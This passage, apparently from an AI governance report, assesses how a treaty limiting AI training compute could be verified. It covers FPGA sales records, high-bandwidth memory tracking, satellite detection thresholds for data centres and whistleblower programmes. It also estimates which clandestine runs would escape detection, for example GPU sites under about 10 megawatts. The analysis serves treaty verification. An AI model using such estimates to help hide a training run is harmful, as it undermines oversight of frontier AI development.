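Better technical methods are unlikely to arrive soon. David (in Somerville) (2026) reviews the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and concludes that the verification tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty signed today would probably have to close data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. The inspectors would need instructions to look for FPGA cards as well as GPUs.

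### What a verifier could observe

FPGA purchases would be the clearest sign of such a run. On the middle estimates, a year-long run of 10^24 operations would take about 1% of the large FPGAs sold worldwide each year, and a run of 10^25 about 10%. A verifier with access to AMD's and Altera's sales records could look for customers whose orders exceeded their ordinary needs. Chips bought through distributors or already in the country would be harder to track. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but nobody publishes a comparable count for FPGAs.

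Tracking high-bandwidth memory from the factory to the finished product would help a verifier count FPGAs without having to define them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, and several of the FPGAs best suited to training contain it, including the V80, the Agilex 7 M-Series and the Stratix 10 NX. The count would miss FPGAs that use ordinary memory modules, but those are usually worse for training.

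Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site could power about 10,000 H100s, enough for 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, or about 31,000 V80s, enough for only 3.9 × 10^24. Running 10^25 operations in a year at one site would take about 26 megawatts with V80s, which satellites should detect, but only about 1 megawatt with H100s. An FPGA cluster is therefore much easier to detect by satellite than an equally capable GPU cluster, though neither would be reliably detectable at 10^24 operations.

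A verifier could also look for the people involved in a violation. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work as verification layers that states could set up with relatively little preparation. These methods work for any type of chip, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An FPGA programme would need circuit designers and compiler engineers as well as AI researchers, so more people would know about it than about a similar project using smuggled GPUs. If experienced FPGA engineers suddenly moved from telecoms or defence companies into an unexplained government project, that would be a useful warning. AI agents could make this sign weaker by reducing how many engineers the project needs.
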